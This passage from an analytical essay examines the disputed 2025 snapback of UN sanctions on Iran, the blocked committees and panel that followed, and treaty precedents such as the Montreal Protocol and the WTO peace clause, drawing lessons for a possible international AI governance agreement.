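A Russian foreign ministry statement goes further, claiming that the Joint Commission never met to consider the January 2020 complaint and that the dispute mechanism never started. Polyanskiy (2025) sent the statement to the Council in *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*.

The E3's evidence makes it hard to accept that the Joint Commission never convened. Josep Borrell, the EU foreign policy chief and the Commission's co-ordinator, acknowledged the E3's complaint on the day they made it. On 26 February 2020 the Commission met "as a follow-up" to his statement on the timetable, and the chair recorded participants' serious concerns about Iran's nuclear commitments. Beutin and colleagues also list meetings on 1 September, 16 December and 21 December 2020, the last between ministers. Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, repeats the claim that the Commission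 never convened but does not address the February meeting.

Whether the E3 *finished* the procedure is a fairer question. The indefinite extension makes it unclear when, or whether, the Commission's stage ended. Security Council Report says the E3 suspended the process. In their June 2025 letter, the E3 said only that they had followed it "as far as possible" and that other participants had not engaged. By November they claimed to have followed the steps in Resolution 2231 "to the letter" (United Nations' *Letter dated 20 November 2025 from the representatives of France, Germany* (2025)). That may be true, but the resolution requires less than the JCPOA does.

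So the objection depends on whether the JCPOA's steps are a legal condition for using paragraph 11. Paragraph 11 does not mention them, and paragraph 10 only encourages their use. The opposing argument is that the Council annexed the JCPOA to its resolution, so readers should treat the two as one text. Paragraph 36 of the JCPOA does put the notification last, after the complaining state has failed to get satisfaction.

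The United States gave the best answer to this in 2020, although it was arguing against the E3 at the time. Craft pointed out that paragraph 7(b) of the resolution makes certain provisions of one annex binding. If attaching a document were enough to make all of it binding, the Council would not have needed that paragraph. This seems right, and it makes the E3's reading of the text the stronger one, even if their record on the procedure is untidy.

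The same argument was also used against Iran. Sedehi observes that when Iran cut back its nuclear commitments in response to the American withdrawal, the E3 replied that it had not exhausted the dispute procedure. The E3 repeated this in August 2025, writing that Iran had activated the procedure only in July 2020, more than a year after it began to breach the deal, and that the other participants had never recognised any earlier attempt.

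Iran gives a different account. In a letter that Iravani (2025) forwarded to the Council in *Письмо Постоянного представителя Исламской Республики Иран при Организации Объединенных Наций*, Araghchi dates Iran's complaint to 10 May 2018, two days after President Trump announced the withdrawal. In a letter published by the IAEA, Iran cites Joint Commission meetings on 25 May and 6 July 2018. On 8 May 2019 Iran told the co-ordinator that it had exhausted the procedure and would start reducing its compliance.

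Each side says it used the mechanism properly and denies that the other did. The co-ordinator recognised the E3's complaint of January 2020 and Iran's of July 2020, but the E3 say that nobody recognised Iran's complaint of 2018. A co-ordinator's acknowledgement is in principle a sensible way to establish when a dispute begins, but Iran regarded the EU, which supplied the co-ordinator, as one of the parties that had broken the deal.

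Araghchi also concluded from Iran's version that the E3 could not open the procedure again, because Iran had already completed it. This is the weakest part of the case, since Paragraph 36 allows any participant to complain about any other, and a finished Iranian complaint about sanctions relief would not have dealt with a European complaint about uranium.

### Good faith in the talks and in the accusation

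The second objection was that the E3 had only pretended to negotiate. Sedehi traces this objection to paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, under which a notifying state describes its good-faith efforts to settle the dispute. Araghchi told the Council on 26 September that Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September to address European concerns over inspections. He said he had also reached an understanding with the French foreign minister two days before the meeting, but that American pressure had ended it.

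In his July letter, Araghchi had made the broader accusation that France, Germany and the United Kingdom supported the Israeli and American attacks. He quoted the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, calling the bombing "dirty work" that Israel was doing "for all of us". He also cited a statement in which the G7 foreign ministers urged Iran not to rebuild its enrichment programme, although the JCPOA had allowed Iran to enrich uranium within limits.

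The E3 replied that they had taken no part in planning or carrying out the attacks. They pointed to two draft settlements that Iran had turned down in 2022, to seven rounds of talks in the year before the notification, and to their July offer.

Iran's complaint has some merit when applied to one of the conditions in that offer. The JCPOA did not oblige Iran to negotiate a new agreement with the United States, which had abandoned the old one and bombed Iran in June. The E3 were using a clause meant to enforce the JCPOA as leverage to get a new agreement.

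However, paragraph 11 requires only that the notifying state believe its accusation, and hard bargaining doesn't show that the E3 doubted theirs. They had strong evidence for it. The E3 put Iran's enriched uranium at more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the agreed limit. According to the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025, this included 408.6 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, when the deal allowed only 3.67 per cent. Inspectors had also lost track of parts of the programme, such as centrifuge production, before the June attacks.

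Iran presents these departures as lawful "remedial measures" taken after others broke the deal first. This argument has some basis, because paragraph 36 lets a participant with an unresolved complaint "cease performing its commitments" in whole or in part. If Iran had completed the procedure in 2019, it could say it was using a remedy the deal provided. But the resolution has no exception for non-performance that the accused state considers justified. If the drafters had included one, someone would have had to decide who broke the deal first each time a state submitted a notification.

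Galbraith's safeguard against abuse was that governments could ignore a notification clearly made in bad faith. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China ignored a notification supported by years of inspection reports, and no one was responsible for checking their claim that it was made in bad faith either.

### Breaking a deal and still enforcing it

The third objection was that the E3 had broken the deal and so could no longer enforce it, an argument lawyers call the *clean hands* doctrine. After the United States withdrew, foreign banks and companies left Iran for fear of American penalties. Iran complained that the E3 had broken their promises to protect these firms and keep trade and banking channels open. The E3 answered that they had kept their own sanctions relief in place and had created INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran.

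The E3's claim in their August letter to have complied "continuously" with the deal is doubtful. Some restrictions on Iran were due to end on 18 October 2023, the deal's "Transition Day", but European governments kept national sanctions in place after that date, citing Iran's non-compliance. They may have had good reason, but Iran gave the same kind of justification for its enrichment, saying that the other side had stopped meeting its obligations first.

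Iran, Russia and China based their legal argument on the International Court of Justice's 1971 *Namibia* opinion. The Court wrote that a party which "does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. This wording fits Iran's argument well, but the facts of the case are less similar. By the time the Court gave its opinion, the UN General Assembly had ended South Africa's international mandate to govern Namibia because of South Africa's conduct. No UN body had made a finding of misconduct against the E3, so Iran, Russia and China were relying on their own.

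The Court has given the doctrine little support in later cases. In *Jadhav*, a case between India and Pakistan, and in *Certain Iranian Assets*, it rejected arguments that the claimant's alleged misconduct was reason to dismiss a claim at the start. In the second case, Iran was the claimant and the United States alleged unclean hands. Sedehi notes that the Court left open whether a state could raise the argument when the judges consider the substance of a case, but that it has been cautious about the doctrine and generally has not accepted it.

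Sedehi thinks the three governments would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith in general. The obvious objection is Craft's, that the JCPOA was a political arrangement and created no legal obligations. Sedehi answers with the *Nuclear Tests* case, in which the Court held that international law prescribes no particular form for taking on obligations, so the parties' intention determines whether they are bound. In the JCPOA's preamble the participants "commit to implement this JCPOA in good faith", which is some evidence that they intended to be bound, though governments also use such language in documents they mean to keep political. Araghchi weakened this argument by stressing in his July letter that the JCPOA was "a Plan of Action and not a treaty".

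He argued that because the deal has "participants" and no "parties", a state holds that status only while it complies in good faith, which makes participation "a dynamic condition". This is almost the opposite of Craft's view that the list of participants was fixed. It also resembles what the E3 told the United States in 2020, that a named state could lose its right to trigger snapback through its conduct.

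The United States had publicly left the deal, while the E3 had stayed in it and kept attending its meetings. A rule that a listed state can trigger snapback until it announces its exit would explain why the American notification failed and the European one did not. It would also be much easier to apply than Araghchi's test, which requires a judgement on years of conduct before anyone can send a valid notification. But the rule appears nowhere in Resolution 2231, and the E3's two positions are consistent only if readers assume it.

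Governments would be at least as tempted to make the clean-hands argument under an AI agreement. If a state complained that promised access to models was late, the developer's home government could answer, sometimes truthfully, that the complaining state had obstructed inspectors or failed to protect the technology it had already received. Unless the agreement specified whether a state in partial breach can still trigger snapback, the party facing restrictions would have a strong incentive to argue that it can't.

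### Two dates and no judge

The dispute over the notification left two incompatible accounts of the law. If the notification was valid, the snapback restored the old sanctions on 28 September 2025. Under paragraph 12, it also cancelled several parts of Resolution 2231, including paragraph 8, which would have ended the resolution on 18 October. If the notification was void, the thirty-day period never began, the old sanctions never returned, and the resolution expired on 18 October.

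Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) took the second view in *Letter dated 18 October 2025 from the representatives of China*, sent on the day of the supposed expiry. They declared every provision of the resolution terminated and the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue closed. In *Letter dated 30 October 2025 from the Permanent Representatives of China*, Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia (2025) circulated a letter from their governments' envoys in Vienna telling the IAEA's director general that his mandate to report under the resolution had lapsed too.

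The E3 replied in November that these claims undermined "the very authority of the Security Council", and reminded other governments that the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. Pompeo had said much the same in 2020, when the E3 were among those refusing to comply. This argument could not settle either dispute, because all sides accepted that the Council's decisions were binding but disagreed about whether the conditions for snapback had been met.

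The 2025 claim got much further than the 2020 claim, although both relied on the same clause. In 2020, thirteen Council members rejected the American notification in writing. In 2025, nine members voted against continuing sanctions relief, and the UN Secretariat, which had stayed out of the earlier dispute, sent member states the notices needed to re-establish the sanctions regime. The outcomes differed because of the notifying states' standing and, probably as much, because of how many governments and officials were willing to accept it. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could deny that the sanctions had returned and act on that position.

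At a Security Council meeting in 2026, the British representative still defended the notification against Russian and Chinese objections and maintained that Resolution 2231 remained in force (United Nations' *Non-proliferation*). A valid notification would automatically bring back the sanctions, but neither the resolution nor the JCPOA named a court or arbitrator to decide whether a notification was valid.

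## What returned in 2025 and what did not

The snapback clause could restore the UN Security Council's old sanctions on Iran without a vote. But the sanctions would not have much effect unless someone watched for violations and enough governments were willing to act. Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned, and kept the monitors from starting work for the following year.

### The duties

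According to the E3, the United States and the UN Secretariat, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 began to apply again at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September 2025. The resolutions place some duties on Iran and others on every UN member.

| Who must comply | Main duties | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Suspend uranium enrichment and let inspectors verify this | 1737, 1929 |
| Iran | Stop work on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | 1929 |
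| Iran | Export no arms | 1747 |
| All states | Buy no arms from Iran | 1747 |
| All states | Sell Iran no major weapons, such as attack helicopters | 1929 |
| All states | Supply no banned nuclear technology or materials | 1737 |
| All states | Freeze the assets of people and companies on the sanctions list | 1737 |

The Secretariat also put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Banks could again look up whose assets they had to freeze. Sedehi reports that Russia complained that UN staff had taken sides in a dispute between Council members, contrary to the independence Article 100 of the UN Charter requires. But leaving the list offline would have favoured Russia's side, just as the Secretariat's inaction in 2020 had favoured opponents of the American claim.

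Some monitoring also resumed. France told the Council in June 2026 that the IAEA was again reporting on Iran's duties under the restored resolutions, according to a United Nations transcript. The agency already had a director and staff, so no Council member could block its work by refusing to appoint them. Iran could still keep the agency's inspectors out. Since the attacks of June 2025, they had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)).

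### A committee that any member could block

The older resolutions relied on two other bodies, a sanctions committee and a panel of experts. Resolution 1737 created the committee in 2006, and all fifteen Council members sit on it. The 1737 Committee decides whom to add to the sanctions list and considers exemption requests and reported violations.

Under the committee's guidelines, which Sedehi summarises, the chair circulates a proposal and the committee adopts it unless a member objects within ten days. The members must also agree on the agenda of each meeting. Russia and China, which said the committee did not exist, could therefore sit on it and block every decision. Some analysts had expected this before the sanctions returned, as Security Council Report (2025) noted.

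The 1737 Committee had no chair. Council members normally agree on the chairs of all their committees together, and in 2026 they could not agree on whether to appoint one for this committee. Russia accused the European members of holding up every other appointment by insisting that the 1737 Committee be on the list. Denmark blamed the members who opposed appointing a chair for it. The deadlock was in its eighth month, a record, when Massoud (2026) reported on it in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, and it had also left committees with no connection to Iran without agreed chairs.

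In the meantime, the Council's monthly president filled in. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States, as president in March, drafted the report that the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days. Russia and China blocked the report, which needed consensus. They also blocked the Council's programme of work for March because it included a briefing on the committee.

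The briefing went ahead anyway, because the Charter allows no veto on procedural questions such as whether to hold a meeting. Russia forced a vote on the agenda and lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In June, under Colombia's presidency, Russia and China again blocked the report and lost the agenda vote by the same count. The Council could therefore debate the committee without receiving its report.

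In April Russia and China also opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. At least some of the committee's work continued, since Latvia told the Council in June that the committee was dealing with exemptions. Nobody stopped this work, perhaps because exemptions loosen sanctions.

A few other sanctions committees have used a reversed default, under which a proposal takes effect unless every member objects. That rule could have prevented much of this, because Russia and China would have needed every other member, including the United States, to object too. But the negotiators in 2015 reversed the vote only for the return of the sanctions and left the committee's ordinary procedure unchanged.

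### The panel of experts and the veto of September 2026

The panel was supposed to investigate and report violations. Resolution 1929 created it in 2010 for an initial one-year term, and the Council then renewed it regularly. Resolution 2231's list of the resolutions that a snapback would restore leaves out Resolution 2224 (2015), the last one to extend the panel's term. So, on the Western reading, the panel returned with about a year to run. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) gives 26 September 2026 as its expiry date. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

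The panel had no members that year. António Guterres had taken no action on the panel after the disputed American notification of 2020, but this time he proposed experts. Their appointment required consensus, and Russia and China rejected all eight candidates. Russia said neither the Council nor the Secretariat had any authority to revive the panel.

On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

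Russia repeated that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and argued that the meeting therefore had no legal basis. China agreed and urged members to respect the expiry date. France, which held the presidency, answered that the snapback had restored Resolution 1929, that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this, and that the Council therefore had to renew the panel.

The veto worked whichever side was right about the law. If the panel already existed, it would end without a renewal, and if it did not, the Council had declined to create one. Vetoes had been useless to Russia and China a year earlier, but here the veto had its usual power because the panel would disappear unless the Council adopted a resolution.

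Jennifer Locetta, the deputy American ambassador, told the Council that it was losing its "principal source of impartial, evidence-based reporting on sanctions violations". She suggested that Russia and China wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran. In June the United States had accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring close-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of delivering attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026. A panel could have examined both claims. Without one, other governments have to judge American accusations that Russia has an interest in rejecting.

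After the vote, the American delegation said it would stop trying to set up the panel and would instead focus on appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list, both of which Russia and China can block.

Liberia had suggested in June that the Council set aside the dispute over whether the sanctions were in force and ask the Secretary-General to arrange temporary reporting by UN staff. This was sensible, but the Council would still have had to make the request, and Russia already regarded the Secretariat's work on the sanctions as unlawful.

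The other option is to monitor the sanctions from outside the UN. After a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of governments formed their own monitoring team. The Associated Press mentions a similar team for Iran, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026), the United States was seeking a new multilateral body by 1 October. Such a team wouldn't need Russian or Chinese consent if its members set it up themselves, but its reports would probably persuade fewer people because the governments that triggered the snapback would help write them.

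### Which governments acted

UN sanctions take effect through national law, so each government has to decide to apply them. On 29 September 2025, the European Union reimposed the UN measures along with its own broader sanctions, which included a ban on buying Iranian crude oil. Japan and Turkey froze the assets of Iranian companies and individuals within days.

Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bahrain, Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly called on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had their own reasons, because Iran had attacked them during the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026.

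Russia and China treat the sanctions as void. Sedehi expects that many other states may also decline to apply them, citing the disagreement in the Council. A state that does so runs little risk at the UN, because the committee cannot agree to pursue a violation.

It is hard to tell how much the restored duties changed in practice. American sanctions had already driven most Western companies out of Iran, and after February the war disrupted trade far more than a UN list could. The UN resolutions had also never banned purchases of Iranian oil, so China could keep buying it without breaching them. The United States could add pressure without the Council. On the day of the veto, it announced penalties against two companies that it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions through digital currency.

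The clause gave willing governments a legal basis for acting. The EU could present its measures as a duty under the UN Charter, and a company in Tokyo or Istanbul was subject to a domestic rule. But the clause gave these governments little help against others that were unwilling to act.

### Lifting sanctions that may not exist

The disagreement over the sanctions also made them harder to remove. In June 2026 Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding that was supposed to secure a ceasefire, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and lead to nuclear talks within 60 days. *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (Arab News, 2026) dates the signing to 14 June. *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* (Berger, 2026) calls it the 17 June agreement and reports that the 60 days ended on 17 August, which fits the later date better. The two governments may have announced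 the deal on one date and formally concluded it on the other.

Iran wanted economic relief, and Arab News reported doubts about whether anyone could deliver it. The United States could lift its own sanctions, but in its view lifting the UN sanctions would also require a new Security Council resolution. France and the United Kingdom had not signed the memorandum, yet the reverse veto would have given each of them a say over a deal between the United States and Iran.

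Russia and China would presumably have welcomed relief, but a vote to "terminate" the sanctions would have implied that the sanctions existed, which both countries had spent months denying. Iran faced the same difficulty in the negotiations, since it would have been making concessions to remove sanctions it called void. A resolution might have avoided this by declaring that no UN sanctions applied to Iran, whatever their earlier status, but the E3 and the United States would still have wanted something in return.

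The memorandum collapsed before anyone had to draft such a text. Iran accused the United States of breaking it by opening a shipping lane outside Iranian control through the strait. Iranian forces attacked ships using the lane, and the United States resumed bombing, with heavy strikes as late as July. On 8 August Iran made a proposal that added war reparations and an American military withdrawal from the region to its demands for sanctions relief. On 17 August the Saudi outlet Al Arabiya reported that the two sides had agreed to extend the 60-day ceasefire. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman appeared to contradict this, saying that negotiations had never begun and that the 60-day period was irrelevant.

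So the memorandum failed for other reasons, but the dispute over the snapback would have been the next obstacle. A promise to lift sanctions is worth less when the parties disagree about which sanctions are in force, and a bank considering a return to Iran would want Washington and Beijing to agree on the answer.

### Automatic rulings without an appeals court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a similar problem for longer. Under the trade system that preceded it, a panel's ruling on a dispute took effect only if all members agreed, so the losing country could block it. Since the WTO began in 1995, its members have adopted a ruling automatically unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Trade lawyers call this *reverse consensus*. The winner has no reason to reject a ruling in its favor, and the members have never rejected one this way.

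A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which is meant to have seven members, with three hearing each case. The founders left appointments to ordinary consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to new ones, complaining that the body exceeded its authority and took too long to decide cases. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since.

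The empty seats also stopped the automatic rule from working. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal against it is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. A losing country can therefore block the ruling by appealing "into the void", as lawyers call it. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

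The WTO process is easier to block than the Iran snapback was, because its automatic step comes after one that any member can prevent. The sanctions on Iran returned, at least for the governments that accepted the notification, because paragraph 11 did not make their return depend on a committee or a panel. Had it required the 1737 Committee to confirm a violation first, Russia and China could have stopped the snapback by objecting.

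The European Union, China and other WTO members responded in 2020 by setting up an alternative appeals system based on arbitration. It binds only the countries that have joined, and the United States has not.

### What can still be blocked

In both cases, governments could block anything that still needed a new vote or appointment, even if the rest of the clause was automatic. This closely matches what happened to the different parts of the Iran sanctions.

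| Part of the sanctions system | Fresh decision needed | Who could block it | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six resolutions | None after a valid notification | No single state | Back in force, though Iran, Russia and China deny it |
| Published sanctions list | Administrative step by UN staff | No Council member alone | Online again |
| Council meetings on the sanctions | Nine votes, with no veto | Seven members withholding support | Held over Russian and Chinese objections |
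| New names on the list | Consensus in the committee | Any member | Blocked |
| Members of the panel | Consensus in the committee | Any member | None appointed |
| Longer term for the panel | Council resolution | Any permanent member | Vetoed |

Drafters can reduce the number of decisions that remain. They can give the work to an existing agency, as the Iran negotiators did with the IAEA. They can also let inspectors stay in office until someone replaces them, or fill vacancies from a list agreed at the start. If a body still ends up with no members, the text can treat the lack of a decision as approval after a fixed number of days. Such a rule would have stopped WTO members from escaping rulings by appealing to a body with no members.

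An AI agreement would need the same care. Its text might restore a compute cap on a fixed date, but if governments still had to agree on who would inspect the data centres, the developer's home government could accept the cap and delay the appointment of inspectors.

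## Clauses that penalise the side that promised a benefit

The sanctions that returned in 2025 fell on Iran, the country that had accepted limits on its nuclear work. A *reversed snapback* would be a snapback clause that restricts the party that promised a benefit and did not deliver it on time. No existing agreement seems to contain a full version, but governments have often tried to penalise a stronger country for a late or broken promise.

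Four of those attempts are useful examples. Iran passed a law in 2020 that set a deadline for sanctions relief. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer ties poor countries' duties to money from rich ones. The WTO shielded farm subsidies from legal challenges until the end of 2003. In 2026, the EU attached conditions to the tariff cuts it had promised the United States.

Iran's law and the Montreal Protocol release the weaker side from its duties. The WTO rule ended a legal immunity, and the EU's regulation lets the EU withdraw a concession. Brazil and the EU had also prepared tariffs in these disputes, which would have put a new restriction on the stronger side.

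### Iran's deadline for sanctions relief

Under the JCPOA, Iran's remedy was the right to stop performing its own commitments. In paragraph 26, Iran said it would treat restored or new nuclear sanctions as grounds for doing so. After the United States withdrew the promised sanctions relief in 2018, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in small steps. In July 2019 it enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent, slightly above the limit, according to the Arms Control Association.

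In December 2020 Iran's parliament turned this right into an ultimatum. Assassins had killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, on 27 November, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* suggests that his death sped up the legislation. The law unconditionally ordered the country's atomic energy agency to start enriching uranium to 20 per cent and to store at least 120 kilograms of it, according to the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. It also said that if certain oil and banking sanctions were still in place after 60 days, Iran would stop applying the additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access at shorter notice. Ordinary inspections would continue.

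President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill and refused to sign it, so the speaker of parliament had it published, as Yeni Safak's *Parliament head declares passage of nuclear law in Iran* (2020) reported. The head of Iran's atomic agency complained that parliament had provided no money. At the end of December the government had still not begun implementing the law, according to Esfandiari's *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law* (2020).

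It was also unclear when the 60 days started. Iran's Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved the bill on 2 December. The Iran Times (2020) counted two months from 12 December, and the Arms Control Association dated the law's enactment to 28 December. Depending on the starting point, the deadline fell between 31 January and 26 February 2021. This uncertainty gave Rouhani some room to negotiate, but between governments that distrusted each other, it could equally have led to an accusation that one side had acted early.

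Enrichment to 20 per cent began in January. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated that Iran could make about 10 kilograms a month, so it would need a year to reach the 120 kilograms the law demanded. The oil and banking relief did not arrive, and on 23 February Iran stopped applying the additional protocol. Two days earlier, it had agreed with the IAEA to keep camera recordings from its declared nuclear sites for three months. According to a timeline in The Iran Primer, the two sides extended this agreement for a month after it expired on 22 May, but did not extend it again when it expired on 24 June.

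The United States and the Europeans lost the limits they had bargained for and some of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme, but they lost no trade, money or legal rights. The talks that opened in Vienna in April 2021 never produced an agreement, and it is hard to credit the law with starting them because President Biden had already said he wanted to return to the deal.

The law failed partly because it put pressure on the wrong party. According to the Iran Times, it gave the EU two months to buy Iranian crude oil at the old level and remove all banking restrictions. European governments could not order private companies to buy the oil, and any company that bought it risked American penalties. The newspaper reported that most people in Europe thought the demand was ridiculous. An access deadline could fail in the same way if it penalised a developer whose home government had forbidden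 the export.

Iran's remedy also did it lasting harm, because the E3 used the uranium it enriched after 2019 as their main evidence when they triggered the snapback in 2025. A state that responded to late AI access by starting a large training run could likewise be accused of breaching first.

A country released from limits on AI development would also need chips to make use of that freedom. Iran could increase uranium enrichment within weeks because it had kept thousands of centrifuges and the people who ran them. Most countries that might accept limits on AI development have no comparable capacity in reserve, so releasing them would do little harm to the leading states.

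### Money for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the parties added a promise of finance and technology, because many poorer countries could not afford to replace the chemicals.

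*Article 5*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), connects that promise to the developing countries' duties. Under paragraph 5, their capacity to make the cuts, and whether they make them, "will depend upon" effective finance and technology transfer. Negotiators had considered a stronger draft in June 1990, also published by UNEP, which would have made the *obligation* to comply "subject to" the finance and technology. In the final version, the duty remains even if no money comes, but a country that falls short can cite the missing money in its defence.

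Suppose a developing country cannot convert its refrigerator factories because a promised grant is late. It may notify the Protocol's secretariat in writing that it has taken all practicable steps and cannot comply because the finance or technology was inadequate. The secretariat forwards the notice to all the parties, who must consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action". Until then, nobody may start the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against that country.

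The protection lasts only until the meeting unless the parties decide to extend it. If they cannot reach consensus, an extension needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. Donors that vote together can therefore block an extension, as well as any action against themselves. Article 5 specifies no such action. A donor that pays late keeps its trade rights, its vote and its own phase-out schedule.

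The article sets out developing countries' own obligations far more exactly. For one group of chemicals, the HCFCs, it requires them to freeze their use in 2013, cut it by 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025, and end it in 2030, with small exceptions. It gives no date by which any money must reach them. The parties had to review the finance and technology transfer by 1995, but the only remedy the article provides for that review is a change to the developing countries' own schedule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same imbalance.

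Even so, the parties kept most of the bargain. Only 24 countries, mostly developed ones, signed the Protocol in 1987, but membership later became almost universal. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* attributes this growth to trade measures combined with finance and technology. By the time developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, the Protocol's Multilateral Fund had paid out about $900 million, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

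Ten countries, including Brazil, China and India, complained of the Fund's "critical financial situation" and of new restrictions on who could draw on it in UNEP's *Annex V*, a declaration from some time after the 1992 Rio conference.

Rich countries probably kept paying partly because they would have suffered if they had stopped. CFCs from China or India would have thinned the ozone layer over everyone, and both countries were large enough for this to matter. A similar clause in an AI agreement might protect a country from punishment if late access prevented it from meeting a commitment, such as installing a monitoring system that the leading states had agreed to supply. The clause would put little pressure on the leading states unless they feared what the country would do once excused.

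### An immunity with an end date

A treaty can also give the stronger side a protection that later expires, instead of releasing the weaker side. The WTO's founding agreements of 1994 did this for farm subsidies. Rich countries agreed to cut their most trade-distorting farm support by 20 per cent over six years, cut spending on export subsidies by 36 per cent, and negotiate further reform. In the same package, developing countries accepted new rules on patents and services.

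The United States and the European Communities did not want other members to sue them over subsidies that the Agreement on Agriculture still allowed. Article 13 of the agreement, the *peace clause*, therefore protected those subsidies from most legal challenges for nine years, until the end of 2003.

This timing put the pressure on the countries paying the subsidies. To keep their protection, they needed the rest of the WTO to agree to an extension, and competing exporters such as Brazil had no reason to agree without further cuts. Trade talks in Cancún broke down in September 2003, and the peace clause expired on schedule three months later, without a vote.

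Brazil complained about American support for cotton in September 2002, before the peace clause expired, arguing that the clause did not apply. The clause protected support for a crop only if it stayed within the level the government had decided on for 1992. In September 2004 a WTO panel found that American cotton support had exceeded that level in every year from 1999 to 2002. It also found that some of the payments had depressed world cotton prices and that WTO rules banned others outright. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings in March 2005.

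Brazil won because the United States had broken a condition of its immunity. The expiry date made no difference to that part of the case. It mattered more for later complaints, because after 2003 a challenger no longer had to prove that a country had exceeded its 1992 level.

The ruling required the United States to withdraw the banned subsidies by July 2005 and deal with the harmful effects of the others by September. In 2006 Congress ended one programme, which paid American mills and exporters to use American cotton. Brazil argued that this was not enough and won a second round of litigation. In 2009 arbitrators decided how much trade Brazil could restrict in response.

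| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | $147.3 million a year, plus an amount that varies with American export credit guarantees | Retaliation approved by the arbitrators |
| Early 2010 | About $829 million | Brazil's calculation of the full amount for that year |
| 2010 to 2013 | $147.3 million a year, in monthly instalments | American payments to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers |
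| October 2014 | $300 million | Final American payment to settle the case |

Brazil planned to impose about $591 million of the 2010 total through tariffs on American goods. The arbitrators also allowed it to suspend obligations on patents, copyright and services once the total passed a threshold. That worried American industries with no connection to cotton. Brazil announced that the tariffs would begin on 7 April 2010, but the two governments reached an interim deal the day before.

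The tariffs never took effect. The United States stopped its regular payments into the fund in the autumn of 2013 and made a final payment a year later, which brought the total to roughly $800 million. In return, Brazil ended the case and promised not to challenge American cotton support under the 2014 farm law while that law remained in force, which amounted to a new peace clause.

This is the only one of the four cases in which a wronged country got a large sum from the stronger one. It took twelve years, and American taxpayers paid while American cotton growers kept receiving support. Brazil had the lawyers to pursue the case and a market large enough to make its tariffs painful. Cotton growers in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali had suffered from the same low prices but received no comparable payments.

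The WTO's reverse consensus rule also helped, because it prevented the United States from blocking the rulings or the authorisation to retaliate. In 2005 the Appellate Body also still had members to hear an appeal.

An AI agreement could use a similar immunity. For example, recipient countries might agree not to bring competition cases against a leading developer for five years, on condition that it provided access on time. If the developer was late, the protection would end without a new vote. But the developer would then face only the risk of a lawsuit, and Brazil's experience suggests that several years could pass before a court penalised it.

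### The EU's conditions on its deal with the United States

On 27 July 2025, in Turnberry, Scotland, the presidents of the United States and the European Commission agreed on a truce in their tariff dispute. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. The EU would abolish its duties on American industrial goods and open its market further to American seafood and farm products. The two sides published the terms in a joint statement on 21 August.

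Donald Trump later accused the EU of delay and threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars if it did not carry out its side of the deal before 4 July 2026, according to Vinetur's *EU approves tariff cuts in deal with US*. On 16 June, the European Parliament voted for the necessary law by 440 to 151, with 50 abstentions (European Parliament summary, *Adjustment of customs duties and opening of tariff quotas*, 2026). The tariff cuts began on 1 July, three days before Trump's deadline.

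The European Parliament had insisted on protection in case the United States broke its promises, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1455* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) provides four ways to end the tariff cuts.

| Provision | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
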